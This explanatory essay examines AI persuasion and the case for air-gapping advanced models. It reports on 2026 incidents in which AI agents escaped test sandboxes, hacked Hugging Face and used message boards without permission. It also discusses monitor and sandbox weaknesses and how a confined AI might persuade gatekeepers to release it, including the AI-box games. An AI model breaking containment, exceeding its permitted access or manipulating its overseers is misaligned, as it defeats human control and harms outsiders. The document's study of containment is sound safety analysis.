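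Skeptics have also given more attention to relationships with chatbots over time. A footnote in *Misinformation reloaded?* called the idea of bots befriending people and then feeding them misinformation "entirely speculative". Two years later, Simon and Altay gave the subject several pages. They still thought close bonds with chatbots were unusual, but expected them to become more common. Their main argument was that people rarely change their politics to match a long-term partner, and mostly choose partners who already agree with them, so there is little reason to expect a chatbot to have more influence.

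The comparison works well for party politics, where people already have fixed loyalties. It is less informative about questions on which people have no settled view, such as whether a strange noise last night was an attack. People also do things for a partner that they would never do for a stranger, including lending money and lying to the police, without changing their political opinions.

Chatbots weaken the distribution argument too, because users come to them. Justin Hendrix notes in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (2026) that millions of people now use chatbots to find information about elections. An outside propagandist can't easily exploit this without building a popular chatbot or tampering with someone else's. Simon and Altay knew of no company that had offered political parties a way to reach users through its chatbot, and they expected a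 public backlash if one tried. But they accept that a company could manipulate users for its own political ends. Distribution is even less of an obstacle if the danger is the AI system itself, as Christiano fears, because a chatbot that people consult every day already has an audience.

### Answers from rivals, officials and platforms

Simon and Altay expect governments and news organisations, as well as propagandists, to use AI, and to use it to inform the public. They also note that platforms often detect and expose large influence operations. Investigators can check a picture of an event against photographs from other angles and ask people who were there. Simon and Altay think people who grow suspicious of online content may rely more on sources they trust. They add that after earlier scares about doctored photographs, society developed new ways to spot manipulation and largely kept its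 trust in pictures.

Better AI helps both those who spread false claims and those who correct them, so this argument does not obviously weaken as models improve. It depends more on whether anyone chooses to correct the claims. Kapoor and Narayanan blamed the Pentagon hoax on Twitter's decision to sell blue ticks, and complained that other platforms were dropping their protections before an election. A ministry that is encouraging violence will not correct the rumour behind it. Simon, Altay and Mercier admit that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies with competitive media, and that they can't rule out worse effects elsewhere. Many of the places at greatest risk of mass violence are outside that group.

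A correction that arrives within an hour is quick enough for an election but may be too late for a crowd that has already gathered.

The two sides partly agree about the slow loss of trust. Schroeder and colleagues think the discovery of a swarm could do harm, because people would stop believing what they read. Simon and Altay worry that exaggerated warnings about AI could have a similar effect by persuading voters that an honest election was rigged, though they expect this effect to be small compared with the other reasons people have lost faith in institutions.

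### Whether past failures came from human limits

Schroeder and colleagues attribute the weak results of Russia's 2016 campaign to the cost and pace of human labour. Sceptics can reply that campaigns with plenty of money and staff also have little effect, which suggests that more labour alone would not make propaganda work. American parties employ thousands of people and can buy almost any advertising they like, yet Simon and Altay cite a review of 40 field experiments in which the estimated average effect of campaign contact and advertising on general-election votes was zero. In another experiment, about 1.7 million voters were shown an average of 754 adverts each over eight months, with minimal impact.

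This is a strong reply to concerns about the volume of messages, but a weaker one to concerns about conversation. Even the richest party has never been able to give every voter a patient, well-informed companion who replies at any hour, so we can't tell from past campaigns how well that would work.

Simon and Altay quote an expert working group whose members all admitted that they had expected AI to play a bigger role in the 2024 elections. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, also accept that the catastrophe some people feared did not happen, but they warn that this "should not be mistaken for stability". Sceptics such as Simon and Altay are cautious about the future too. They think the evidence so far rules out strong, measurable effects on elections, but not subtle ones, and they say that overreacting to AI may turn out to do less harm than underreacting.

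### From belief to mass violence

Even a successful lie does not supply the weapons, organisers or official tolerance that mass killing needs. Simon and Altay similarly argue that in authoritarian states, surveillance, intimidation and political violence threaten political choice more than AI does.

Mercier adds a reason to doubt that believers will act. He told Wiblin that an employee who sees the boss shredding documents and really suspects a crime will probably keep quiet out of fear. Yet people who say that an all-powerful CIA carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001 announce it freely, as though the CIA would never harm them. Their belief doesn't guide their behaviour the way a belief about their own workplace would.

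Smaller attacks need less preparation. The Walrus, a Canadian magazine, reports the view of the political scientist Gilles Verniers that rumours on WhatsApp have led to lynchings in India. A few dozen people with sticks can kill a stranger before the police arrive. Spreading such violence across a region is harder, and this part of the sceptical case should hold up well against better AI, because even very persuasive messages can't supply a village with rifles or stop an army from intervening.

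Organisation is the exception, because much of it consists of telling people where to go, when to be there and who is bringing the fuel, and an AI agent could do that for thousands of people at once. But the agent would still lack a militia commander's power to reward and punish. An operation would therefore be most dangerous where commanders and weapons were already in place and the authorities were already hostile to the victims, because it would only need to provide a pretext and some coordination.

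### What an average can hide

Most of the sceptics' evidence consists of averages, and an average effect can be close to zero even if a few people change a great deal. In 2016 many Americans said they believed that a pizzeria in Washington was hiding a child abuse ring. Nearly all of them did nothing about it, as Mercier's theory would predict, but one man drove from North Carolina with a rifle and fired it inside the restaurant, though nobody was hurt.

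If an operation reached 50 million people and drove one in a million of them to violence, it would produce 50 attackers. An experiment with 100,000 participants would most likely include nobody who reacted that way, and it would correctly show that the messages had almost no effect on average. Larger experiments would not solve the problem, because researchers cannot ethically try to drive people to violence.

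Sceptics can fairly reply that 50 people scattered across a country, who have never met, would commit 50 separate crimes. That would be terrible, but it would probably fall short of mass violence unless the attacks set off reprisals. Rare reactions lead to a catastrophe more easily when the people who have them hold unusual power. *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots* puts persuading military officials to attack another country at the most extreme end of its scale of possible harms.

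Sheer volume doesn't help an influence operation much in starting a military attack. If 200 people in a country could start one, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of being swayed, the operation would sway at least one of them about once in 5,000 attempts. It would have to pick out those people and work on them individually, which a capable AI system might do well, given months of private conversation. But officers have colleagues, written procedures and other sources of information, and the attack would need several of them to cooperate. Persuasion might be enough to fool one general, but stopping everyone around that general from checking the story is much harder and might require hacking the systems they would use to check it.

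## The case for disconnecting advanced AI systems from outside networks

People who doubt that AI could talk a general into starting a war may still want developers to keep their most capable models off the internet. *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* calls for this because of hacking. It appeared on 13 October 2026, after models from several companies had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' computers. Its 420 signatories, who include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, come from 34 countries, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Many of them, such as the Stanford cryptographer Dan Boneh, work on computer security rather than AI. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign.

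### What the open letter recommends

The signatories conclude from the break-ins that developers can't yet ensure that models behave predictably, so the field needs more research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend). They also say that the companies neglected standard security practices and that stronger sandboxes could have prevented the incidents. They expect later incidents to do far more damage to critical infrastructure unless practices change immediately.

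The signatories' first recommendation is that organisations that develop, deploy or test cyber-capable models should adopt "high-assurance containment systems" at once and "initially default to airgapping" the models. Cyber-capable models can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The signatories use "airgapping" to mean disconnecting from the internet, which is less strict than Shirey's definition.

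The second recommendation is to set up an international body, in consultation with governments and with experts in both AI and security. It would standardise alignment and containment methods that give a model more access to the outside world, including the internet, than an air gap allows. It would also keep a record of containment failures. The third recommendation is to require organisations to report such failures to the body, which would eventually make them public.

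The signatories want an air gap only while researchers work out safer ways to connect, and they accept that some models will be online in the meantime. For those models, they want developers to weigh what a model is allowed to do against how hard its actions are to predict.

Press coverage made the proposal sound stricter. Landymore (2026), in *Godfathers of AI Say Models Are So Out of Control*, wrote that models should stay off the internet "until they're proven safe", a condition that does not appear in the letter. Reuters reported that the signatories thought voluntary commitments by industry were not enough, a month after several AI companies had signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. The letter does not mention such commitments, though its call for compulsory reporting is consistent with that view. An earlier group of scientists had gone further, proposing national authorities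 to handle AI incidents and, in the long term, an international body to prevent the development of some models (Fortune, 2024).

The *Open Letter* does not set a threshold for how good at hacking a model must be to count as cyber-capable, and most leading models of 2026 might qualify. It also does not say what evidence would be enough to end the default. The word "deploy" is another problem, because no company can put a strict air gap around a model that it has released to the public. The recommendation is easiest to apply to testing, where the incidents that prompted it took place.

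### Earlier proposals to confine AI

People have written about confining powerful AI systems for decades, and for most of that time they expected confinement to fail. In a 1993 essay, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asked readers to imagine being shut in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. He suggested that within a few years the prisoner would come up with helpful advice that also happened to lead to freedom.

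Yudkowsky's *AI-Box Experiments*, posted to a mailing list in July 2002, describes two role-play tests of whether a person could be persuaded to release a confined AI system. Other list members had argued that developers could keep an AI system in sealed hardware, able to communicate only by text with its programmers, and that a programmer could always refuse to release it. Yudkowsky played the AI system in private chats of at least two hours each with two of these members, Nathan Russell and David McFadzean. He promised to pay Russell $10, and later McFadzean $20, if they still refused at the end, but both agreed to let him out.

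Yudkowsky has never revealed how he persuaded the gatekeepers to release the AI system, and he called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The gatekeepers were playing a game and had very little to lose by releasing it. Each of them was also alone, and Yudkowsky's later rules for future tests did not allow the gatekeeper to consult friends or a committee. The tests therefore give little idea of how a company with several independent reviewers would do. They were still influential because they shifted attention from the strength of the AI system's confinement to the person guarding it.

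Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, studied an "Oracle AI", which only answers questions. They thought such a system might be safer than an unrestricted one but could still be dangerous, since people act on its answers.

In the ninth chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes physical from informational containment, according to a summary from IEET, a think tank on emerging technology. Physical containment means shutting the machine in and removing devices such as robotic arms. The room would also need a metal shield, because a system might produce radio signals by moving electrons around inside its own processor. Bostrom uses examples like this to warn that a box can have weaknesses its builders never think of and can give them a false sense of security. Informational containment restricts what passes in and out, starting with the internet link.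 At its most extreme, the system could answer only yes or no. Somebody would still have to read the answers, though, and Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?* quotes Bostrom as saying, "Human beings are not secure systems".

In an interview excerpted in Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015), he nevertheless said that limiting a system's abilities, for instance by denying it internet access, could help in the early stages of development, but that nobody should expect to hold a superintelligent one for long. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, compares confinement to slowing down AI research, because it gives people time to find a better solution but someone less careful may build an unconfined system in the meantime. IAI's *The AI containment problem* similarly describes lasting confinement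 as unlikely and says it might only give researchers "a little more time".

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a hypervisor designed to confine AI models. A hypervisor is software that runs other programs in a closed compartment and controls their access to the hardware. In normal operation, a model could still exchange data with the outside world through channels that the hypervisor monitors. If the model misbehaved, administrators could restrict or close those channels, or cut the power and physically disconnect the cables. As a last resort, they could flood or burn the data centre.

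The Berkman Klein Center, the Harvard institute that Mickens directs, describes Guillotine as "air-gapped", but in the paper physical disconnection is a backup in case the software barriers fail. To avoid relying on a lone gatekeeper, Mickens and colleagues want seven administrators. Any three could tighten the restrictions, but loosening them would take five, so a model would have to win over most of the group. Unlike the signatories of the 2026 letter, who could cite actual break-ins, the researchers acknowledged that their argument was speculative because the systems they feared did not exist yet, but they pointed to climate change as a problem that people would have done better to tackle early.

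### Why supporters want connection to be the exception

The modern argument starts from the difficulty of predicting how a model will behave. Mickens and colleagues note that leading models contain hundreds of billions of numerical parameters or more, and that people cannot directly understand how these produce an output. A model's own explanation of its reasoning may be wrong, and the model may behave well during training and differently afterwards. Testing helps, but it covers only the situations that testers think of.

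*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) adds a mathematical reason for caution. Suppose a checking program could always determine correctly whether running any other program would harm people. Someone could then give it a program that runs a calculation and does something harmful once it ends. To judge this program, the checker would have to determine whether the calculation ever ends. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can do that for every calculation, so a perfect checker is impossible. An imperfect checker could still be right about a particular model, or could block every program it couldn't classify. But the proof gives some support for preferring barriers that don't depend on predicting what a program will do.

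Software barriers have a different weakness. They work only if nobody has made a serious mistake in writing or configuring them. A firewall may have hundreds of rules, and one bad rule can go unnoticed for years because no one has a reason to look for it. A cyber-capable model stuck on a difficult task may well look for one. After OpenAI's models got past the network restrictions on a test, security experts said in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) that ordinary restrictions might no longer be enough for the models best at hacking. Mickens and colleagues want the physical switches even with mathematical proof that their hypervisor contains no such errors, which they also want.

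An air gap's protection does not depend on what the model is trying to do. If a computer has no network cable and no wireless hardware, even a model that is very skilled at hacking has nothing to connect to. Someone who knows nothing about AI can check this by looking at the machine. An air gap replaces a hard software problem with an easier one about equipment and staff. It does not remove the problem entirely, because people can still make mistakes, such as plugging in a laptop to copy a file.

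A developer who plans to disconnect an AI system only after spotting trouble may be too slow. The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, described the attack by OpenAI's models as a barrage that no human attacker could have managed. Disconnecting the system also doesn't undo the theft of passwords and files. An air gap set up in advance removes the need for staff to react in time.

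Supporters conclude that developers should have to justify connecting a model, rather than critics having to justify disconnecting it. The *Open Letter*'s default of disconnection puts the burden of proof on developers, though the letter does not use that phrase. Bengio, Hinton and others had used it in *Science* in 2024, when they argued that developers of the most advanced AI should have to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits.

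The case for disconnection depends on who bears the harm from a mistake. A developer that disconnects a well-behaved model loses time and money, but if it connects a model that behaves badly, much of the harm falls on outsiders who never agreed to the risk. Suppose a live connection saves $1,000 on each test run, and a breakout would cost other people $500,000. The connection is worth having only if the chance of a breakout is below one in 500 per run. By a statistical rule of thumb, after *n* runs without a failure, the true failure rate is probably below 3/*n*, so the developer would need about 1,500 clean runs to show this. If a breakout could do $500 million of damage, the developer would need 1.5 million. The test runs would also have to resemble the real ones, and the model would have to behave the same way in both.

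This argument is strong for tests of hacking ability, where the danger is high and testers can build a simulated network for the model to attack. It is weaker where nobody could meet the burden of proof. A model that has always been offline provides limited evidence about how it would act online, so a demand for proof could turn a temporary default into a permanent one. The proposed international body is meant to prevent that by developing intermediate steps, but until it exists, each company would decide when it had proved enough.

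### Extending the argument to influence operations

An air gap around a developer's systems does little to prevent misuse. For the *Open Letter*'s argument to cover influence operations as well as hacking, supporters would therefore also have to argue that an AI system might start an influence operation itself, from inside those systems.

That extra claim is harder to defend than the equivalent claim about hacking. A model can start hacking without any larger goal, because breaking into a computer can help with an ordinary technical task, for instance by providing a file the model needs. Changing public opinion rarely helps with a coding test, though it could help with other work. An agent instructed to collect signatures for a petition might invent supporters and harass opponents, but the result would probably fall far short of mass violence. A campaign on the scale that Christiano fears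 would need a system that aimed to escape human control and treated public confusion as a way to do it.

The 2026 incidents offer only slight support for this case. Landymore reports that in one of them, about 1,000 OpenAI agents took over online message boards to communicate with one another. The agents used the public internet without permission, but they were not trying to influence the public.

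Other parts of the argument apply better to information operations. Developers can't predict a model's messages any more reliably than its hacking, and physical disconnection blocks social media posts just as surely as attacks on servers. The point about speed applies to a forged missile warning, which might do its damage within minutes, but much less to a swarm that has to befriend people for months, since staff would have that long to notice the traffic.

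An air gap also leaves the model able to communicate with the people who operate it. An engineer who came to believe that the system deserved its freedom, or that it could cure a sick relative if it were online, could carry a file out or plug in a network cable. Yudkowsky and Bostrom worried about this kind of persuasion, which requires convincing one person rather than a whole country.

### Nuclear plants and classified networks

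Supporters of confinement often point to other dangerous or sensitive systems. The Berkman Klein Center likens Guillotine to the containment structures of nuclear power plants. These thick shells, usually made of concrete and steel, hold radioactive material in even when the operators have misunderstood what is happening inside the reactor. An air gap likewise works whether or not anyone understands the model.

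Nuclear plants isolate their computers too. Guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts the systems that run and protect the reactor at the most secure level and lets data flow only outwards from there. Many plants enforce this with a data diode, a device whose hardware can transmit in only one direction. Office staff can then see the reactor's temperature without being able to send the reactor commands. Software alone may not be enough. In 2003, a computer worm got into the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio through a contractor's connection that bypassed the firewall, and it disabled a safety display for nearly five hours. The reactor was already shut down at the time.

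But a plant's computer defences mainly stop outsiders' commands from getting in, whereas an AI developer needs to stop a model's commands from getting out, so a diode that lets data flow outwards would point the wrong way. Classified government networks are a closer match because they can accept information from less secret sources while tightly restricting what leaves. A diode pointing inwards could supply an isolated model with fresh web pages that someone outside had selected, and the model would have no way to reply.

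Classified networks also show that an isolated model can be useful. In 2024 Microsoft set up a version of GPT-4 for American intelligence agencies on a system with no internet connection. This suits analysts who already work inside a closed network, but it would not suit a company with millions of customers. Isolation also does not stop someone with authorised access from carrying data out, as the US Army analyst Chelsea Manning did with hundreds of thousands of documents in 2010.

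Reactors and secret documents do not search for flaws in the barriers around them. A closer comparison to an advanced AI system is the live malware that antivirus researchers run on isolated computers to see what it does. The researchers can leave the malware there because they only want to study it, but an AI developer usually hopes to sell the model. The malware comparison therefore works well for tests of a model's hacking ability but poorly for a public release.

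Supporters of disconnection want the burden of proof to fall on AI developers, as it falls on nuclear companies. In American licensing hearings, a company that wants to run a reactor has to make the case that the reactor is safe, but it can draw on decades of records about how pumps, valves and control systems fail. AI developers have few comparable records, which is one reason the *Open Letter* calls for compulsory reporting of containment failures.

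## The case against relying on disconnection

Critics of disconnection disagree with one another as much as with its supporters. Some blame the 2026 break-ins on careless engineering and think better engineering or existing law can prevent further break-ins without an air gap. Others take the danger at least as seriously as the signatories of the *Open Letter* do, but doubt that people can confine a very capable system and still get any use out of it.

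### Whether the sandboxes were just badly built

Yann LeCun is the most prominent defender of the engineering view. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that LeCun told Fortune he had "zero concerns" about the incidents. He called them "totally preventable" and said many AI labs lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", but their sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed".

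OpenAI's own publications support part of this argument. OpenAI explains that before its models broke into Hugging Face, it had turned off internet access for some tasks but let models connect to a third-party service to install software. This was filtered access rather than an air gap. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI also accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. A good security team might have caught both problems.

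LeCun's claim about the agents is weaker, because people had set them a task but nobody had asked them to attack another company. OpenAI wrote that earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of a sandbox, while a newer one often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside it. A sandbox that had worked for years could therefore fail without anyone weakening it.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus drew the opposite conclusion from the same events. In *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (Marcus, 2026), he argued that similar incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic showed that current agents "simply cannot be trusted". He wants companies to withdraw the agents until they can fix them, as a carmaker would recall cars with defective brakes. But we would also expect this pattern if both companies were bad at security, so we can't tell from the incidents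 who is right.

Supporters of disconnection can accept most of LeCun's diagnosis, since the signatories also blamed poor security. If AI labs are as bad at security as he thinks, that is a reason to give them a barrier that takes less skill to build. LeCun could answer that a company careless enough to leave a hole in its sandbox would probably also leave a cable plugged in. That may be true, but a connected cable is easy to spot.

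### Whether existing law is enough

Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, thinks regulators already have the powers they need. According to Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), she told Reuters that the EU's AI Act covers the whole life of a model and requires risk assessments, outside experts and continued monitoring. In late August 2026, the European Commission asked more than 30 AI companies about their safety and security measures. The Act limits fines for providers of general-purpose models to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 7% limit that Dunya News reports is for banned uses of AI.

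The Ukrainian site InternetUA, in *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026), reports Virkkunen's warning that very serious incidents could happen without proper safeguards, and that competition may lead companies to release products they have not tested enough. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) notes that she is still seeking an international agreement on AI security. She disagrees with the signatories mainly about whether Europe already has adequate compulsory rules.

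Legal experts question how far those rules reach, as Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. One difficulty is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which is when the break-ins happened, but does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. A company could argue that it was running a closed test, and the Commission could reply that the test stopped being closed when the model reached somebody else's server. In mid-October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the first test of enforcement, so regulators had no earlier cases to go by.

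Supporters of disconnection can also argue that the law and an air gap serve different purposes. The law can make a company responsible for preventing break-ins and fine it after the damage is done, but the company still needs some way to prevent break-ins. A regulator could even require that certain models be tested only offline.

### Whether ordinary security practice is enough

For decades, companies have used sandboxes, restricted permissions and monitoring to run untrusted software, and some security specialists would extend these methods to AI agents. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, points out that isolation does not address what an agent may do at a destination it has permission to reach. In its example, an agent's permissions specified which part of a gym's booking system it could use, but not whose reservation it could act on. An air gap would have protected the other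 members only by preventing the agent from booking anything.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats sandboxes as one layer of protection alongside alignment, monitoring and safeguards that block harmful actions. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), simple detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass worrying cases to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

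An hour is a long time when agents can attack faster than any human hacker, so it matters whether the sandbox holds in the meantime, and ordinary sandboxes may not. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026), a post on Bruce Schneier's blog, quotes a tester who put OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a real one. The model escaped often enough to convince the tester that no off-the-shelf virtual machine could contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills.

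OpenAI then tried this on a larger scale with its own, stronger defences. In another article, *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (2026), Constantin describes how the company had teams of its best models attack these defences, using hundreds of billions of tokens. Some agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, and OpenAI sent fixes to the makers of several widely used programs, including the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. OpenAI said the agents found no easy way out that its monitors would miss, but it expects future models to find flaws it doesn't know about.

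Both sides can cite this result. The layers worked, in that monitoring made up for failures in the sandbox. But that is OpenAI's judgement of its own models as of October 2026, and the layers worked only after an effort far beyond ordinary practice. OpenAI did not think ordinary practice was enough. It now trains its most advanced models on an offline copy of the web and intends to continue until better safeguards exist. It has not adopted a true air gap because its tests still need some outside links to run and to let staff monitor them.

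### Chalmers's dilemma

Those links are a small example of a problem that the philosopher David Chalmers described in 2010. Chalmers imagined researchers building advanced AI systems in a simulated world to see how the systems behaved before giving them any power over the real one. If no information can leave the simulation, the researchers can't observe it, and there is little point in building it. But once they observe it, information has entered their world and may affect what they do next.

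The researchers can presumably also open the simulation, so a system that wants to get out only has to persuade them to do so, for instance by telling them how many lives it could save with access to the outside world. Chalmers thought that refusing to talk to the system would not be enough, because a vastly more intelligent system that had read human writing could work out how its observers think and behave in whatever way would lead them to release it. Researchers would therefore also have to keep out information about people, though even the design of the simulated world might reveal something about them. Chalmers concluded that confining such a system was almost certainly impossible.

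Today's developers break his condition from the start, because they train their models on enormous amounts of human writing.

However, the argument doesn't show that every output is equally dangerous. A tester checking whether a model can hack may need only a pass or fail mark on each of 100 tasks, which gives the model very little opportunity to persuade anyone. An engineer who spends all day discussing the company's plans with the model gives it far more. The dilemma is therefore serious for a system meant to act as an adviser, but much less so for a narrow test.

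Chalmers also thought confinement was worth trying with early systems. He expected it to give researchers at least some time to observe them, and suggested opening the barriers in stages if the systems proved safe. The *Open Letter* similarly proposes an air gap first and more access later.

The dilemma's importance depends partly on how persuasive AI can become. If Hugo Mercier is right that people are hard to fool, an engineer who knows the risks should usually be able to resist an AI's persuasion, which makes an air gap more reliable. Anyone who expects AI systems to talk crowds into violence has less reason to trust an air gap, since such a system might also persuade the engineer.

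### What the AI-box games can show

The most famous evidence on this point comes from role-plays in which Eliezer Yudkowsky posed as a confined AI system. *Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three more games he played after winning the first two. People had begun to offer him thousands of dollars if he could get them to let him out, and the money tempted him. He won the first of these games and lost the next two, then stopped because he didn't like who he became when he started to lose.

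Three wins in five games is impressive for one person typing messages, but it tells us little about how often such an attempt would succeed. Even with a random sample of five gatekeepers, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would be about 15% to 95%. These gatekeepers were not a random sample, because the first two were people who could not imagine giving in, while Yudkowsky thought the later ones were merely curious. Both gatekeepers with $10 or $20 at stake released him, and two of the three with thousands at stake did not. People may guard a system better when they have more to lose, but five games are too few to establish that.

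Yudkowsky's secrecy about his methods is a bigger problem than the numbers, because nobody else can judge whether his arguments would work on someone guarding a real system. A gatekeeper might have given in for a reason that applies only in the game, such as wanting to make others take AI risk more seriously. Other people have played since, with mixed results. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a gatekeeper giving in, while some people who played the AI failed to get out. Players choose whether to write about their games, so counting their reports would not give a reliable success rate.

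The AI-box games count against the claim Yudkowsky wanted to test, that no words could ever make a determined person give in. But they are poor evidence that a real gatekeeper would usually fail, because his rules require the gatekeeper to keep talking for the full two hours, whereas a real engineer can log off and decide the next day.

Supporters can also add more gatekeepers, such as the seven administrators that Mickens and colleagues proposed, five of whom would have to agree. If each independently had a 60% chance of giving in, matching Yudkowsky's record, the model would succeed about 42% of the time. If each had a 15% chance, it would succeed about once in 800 attempts. So a committee is a strong safeguard only when its members are already hard to persuade. It is also weaker than these figures suggest if members influence each other, as colleagues tend to do.

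### What industry learned from air gaps

Operators of factories, water systems and power grids have much more experience with isolation than AI developers do. Many engineers used to think an air gap would protect the computers that run pumps, valves and production lines. Eric Byres, a control-systems engineer, called this a myth in 2013. He argued that these computers need a steady supply of updates, corrections and production recipes from outside. If a company removes the network connection, its staff bring the files in on laptops and memory sticks, which are harder to manage and just as easy to infect.

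Companies rarely achieve the isolation they think they have. Byres quoted Sean McGurk, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity centre, who said that in hundreds of assessments of private companies, his colleagues had never found a control network that was separate from the office network. They found an average of 11 direct connections between the two, and as many as 250. People usually add such connections for sensible reasons. The International Society of Automation (ISA) mentions temporary remote access, which is usually legitimate but leaves a hole in the barrier.

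Inconvenience has a similar effect. In *The Risk of Air Gaps* (2009), the computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis described an organisation with an air gap. He set up an internal wiki to help staff work together, but the gap shut out about half of them. He was most worried that some employees were finding dubious ways around the gap because it was so awkward.

The other common complaint is that air gaps give false assurance. In a post about governments' use of separate networks, Microsoft warned that people who believe an air gap protects them may neglect basic precautions. Isolated machines may also miss updates that fix known flaws. Attackers have compromised isolated systems, including some at Iranian nuclear facilities.

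Byres worked for a maker of industrial firewalls and Microsoft sells cloud services, so both had a commercial interest in the question, but neither rejected all air gaps. Microsoft accepted them for classified military networks and nuclear plants, where a break-in could do enough harm to justify an air gap's drawbacks, and Byres believed that reactor controls really were isolated. Automation World's *Spanning the Air Gap* also says that air gaps provide security if people set them up and maintain them properly.

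A network with 11 connections to the office does not have an air gap, so McGurk's figures show that companies failed to maintain one, not that a real one would have failed. An AI laboratory might do better, because it could isolate a few test machines for a few weeks, while a factory may have to isolate its equipment for thirty years.

But AI researchers change their software constantly and want to take results and code away with them, so they would probably carry things across the gap far more often than factory engineers do. Each crossing is a chance for someone to make a mistake, or to decide to connect the system by cable because it would be easier.

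### What isolation costs

A model trained without the live web may be worse at using it. An agent that has only seen stored pages has had no practice with a booking form that rejects a date or a shop that runs out of stock halfway through an order. Developers can build imitation websites that respond to the agent, but they have to think of such problems in advance. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls the company's own substitute "an offline world". Supporters of disconnection can reply that developers could let a model practise on selected live sites later, once they know more about how it behaves, though this would add a stage to its training.

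In August 2026, OpenAI said that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and so was a significant share of the work on its Astra model, until staff could move it to more secure systems. Constantin reports a second pause of 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October, after a model in training got online through a badly configured server. The two pauses in the summer and early autumn total 25 days, though they did not cover exactly the same work.

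Monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored, the equivalent of about 200 extra chips for every 1,000 running models. A company that left its models online would need monitoring at least as much, so this extra computing power shouldn't be counted against isolation. OpenAI uses both isolation and monitoring because it doesn't fully trust either.

Much of the delay also came from adding barriers to a running system after a break-in. A developer that had isolated its tests from the beginning would have faced some of the same expense but avoided the emergency. Some of the delay that critics blame on isolation therefore came from introducing it late.

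According to Microsoft's post, a separate network also needs its own servers, which have to be large enough for the busiest day and stand partly idle on the others, and staff waste time moving information between devices. For an AI company, the bigger loss may be the work that a connected model could have done. Anthropic says in *How we contain Claude across products* that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. It now gives that access routinely, and says its developers are more productive as a result. Anthropic argues that as agents take on work that used to need a whole team, companies lose more by not using them, though it accepts that the damage agents could do grows as well.

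Companies do put up with isolation when their own property is at risk. Dataconomy (2025) reported that OpenAI was keeping proprietary technology on offline computers to protect its secrets. OpenAI evidently accepted the inconvenience when it, rather than an outsider, would have suffered the loss.

The hardest drawback to avoid is the risk of falling behind. If only one developer disconnects its models, it may lose customers to a less careful company, which might then build the most capable models. Governments have similar fears. InternetUA reports that the United States and China have both rejected calls to slow down because doing so would put them at a disadvantage.

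The leading American companies have so far moved in the same direction, but none of them has to stay offline if a rival reconnects. Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations on 9 October, two weeks before OpenAI announced its change to training. Soares reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a pause so that safety research could catch up, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea, as did Elon Musk. Even so, a company that believes it is a month behind will be under pressure to find reasons why its own models are safe enough.

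## How much AI changes people's opinions in experiments

Experiments on AI persuasion offer some support to both Hinton and his sceptics. Recent models change people's stated opinions more than trained human persuaders do, at least in written conversations that people are paid to have. But most of the change fades within months, and opinions are much harder to change when people are using AI for their own purposes.

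### How a persuasion experiment works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can win support for a higher minimum wage. They recruit 2,000 people, ask each how much they agree with the policy on a scale from 0 to 100, and split them at random into two equal groups. One group talks to a chatbot that argues for the increase. The comparison group talks to a chatbot about something unrelated, such as the weather. Everyone then answers the question again.

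Because chance decided who went into each group, the two groups should be alike in age, politics and everything else, apart from small accidental differences. If average agreement is 59 in the first group and 50 in the second, the persuasion effect is 9 percentage points. The accidental differences make that figure uncertain. If people's answers have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they vary) of 25 points, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 × 25 × √(2/1,000), or 2.2 points, on either side, giving a range of 6.8 to 11.2 points.

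The nine-point shift is an average. It could have come from everyone moving nine points or from a tenth of people moving ninety, so we can't infer from it how many people changed sides. Other studies measure the share of people who support a policy, and in those a nine-point effect means nine more supporters per hundred people.

### Early results

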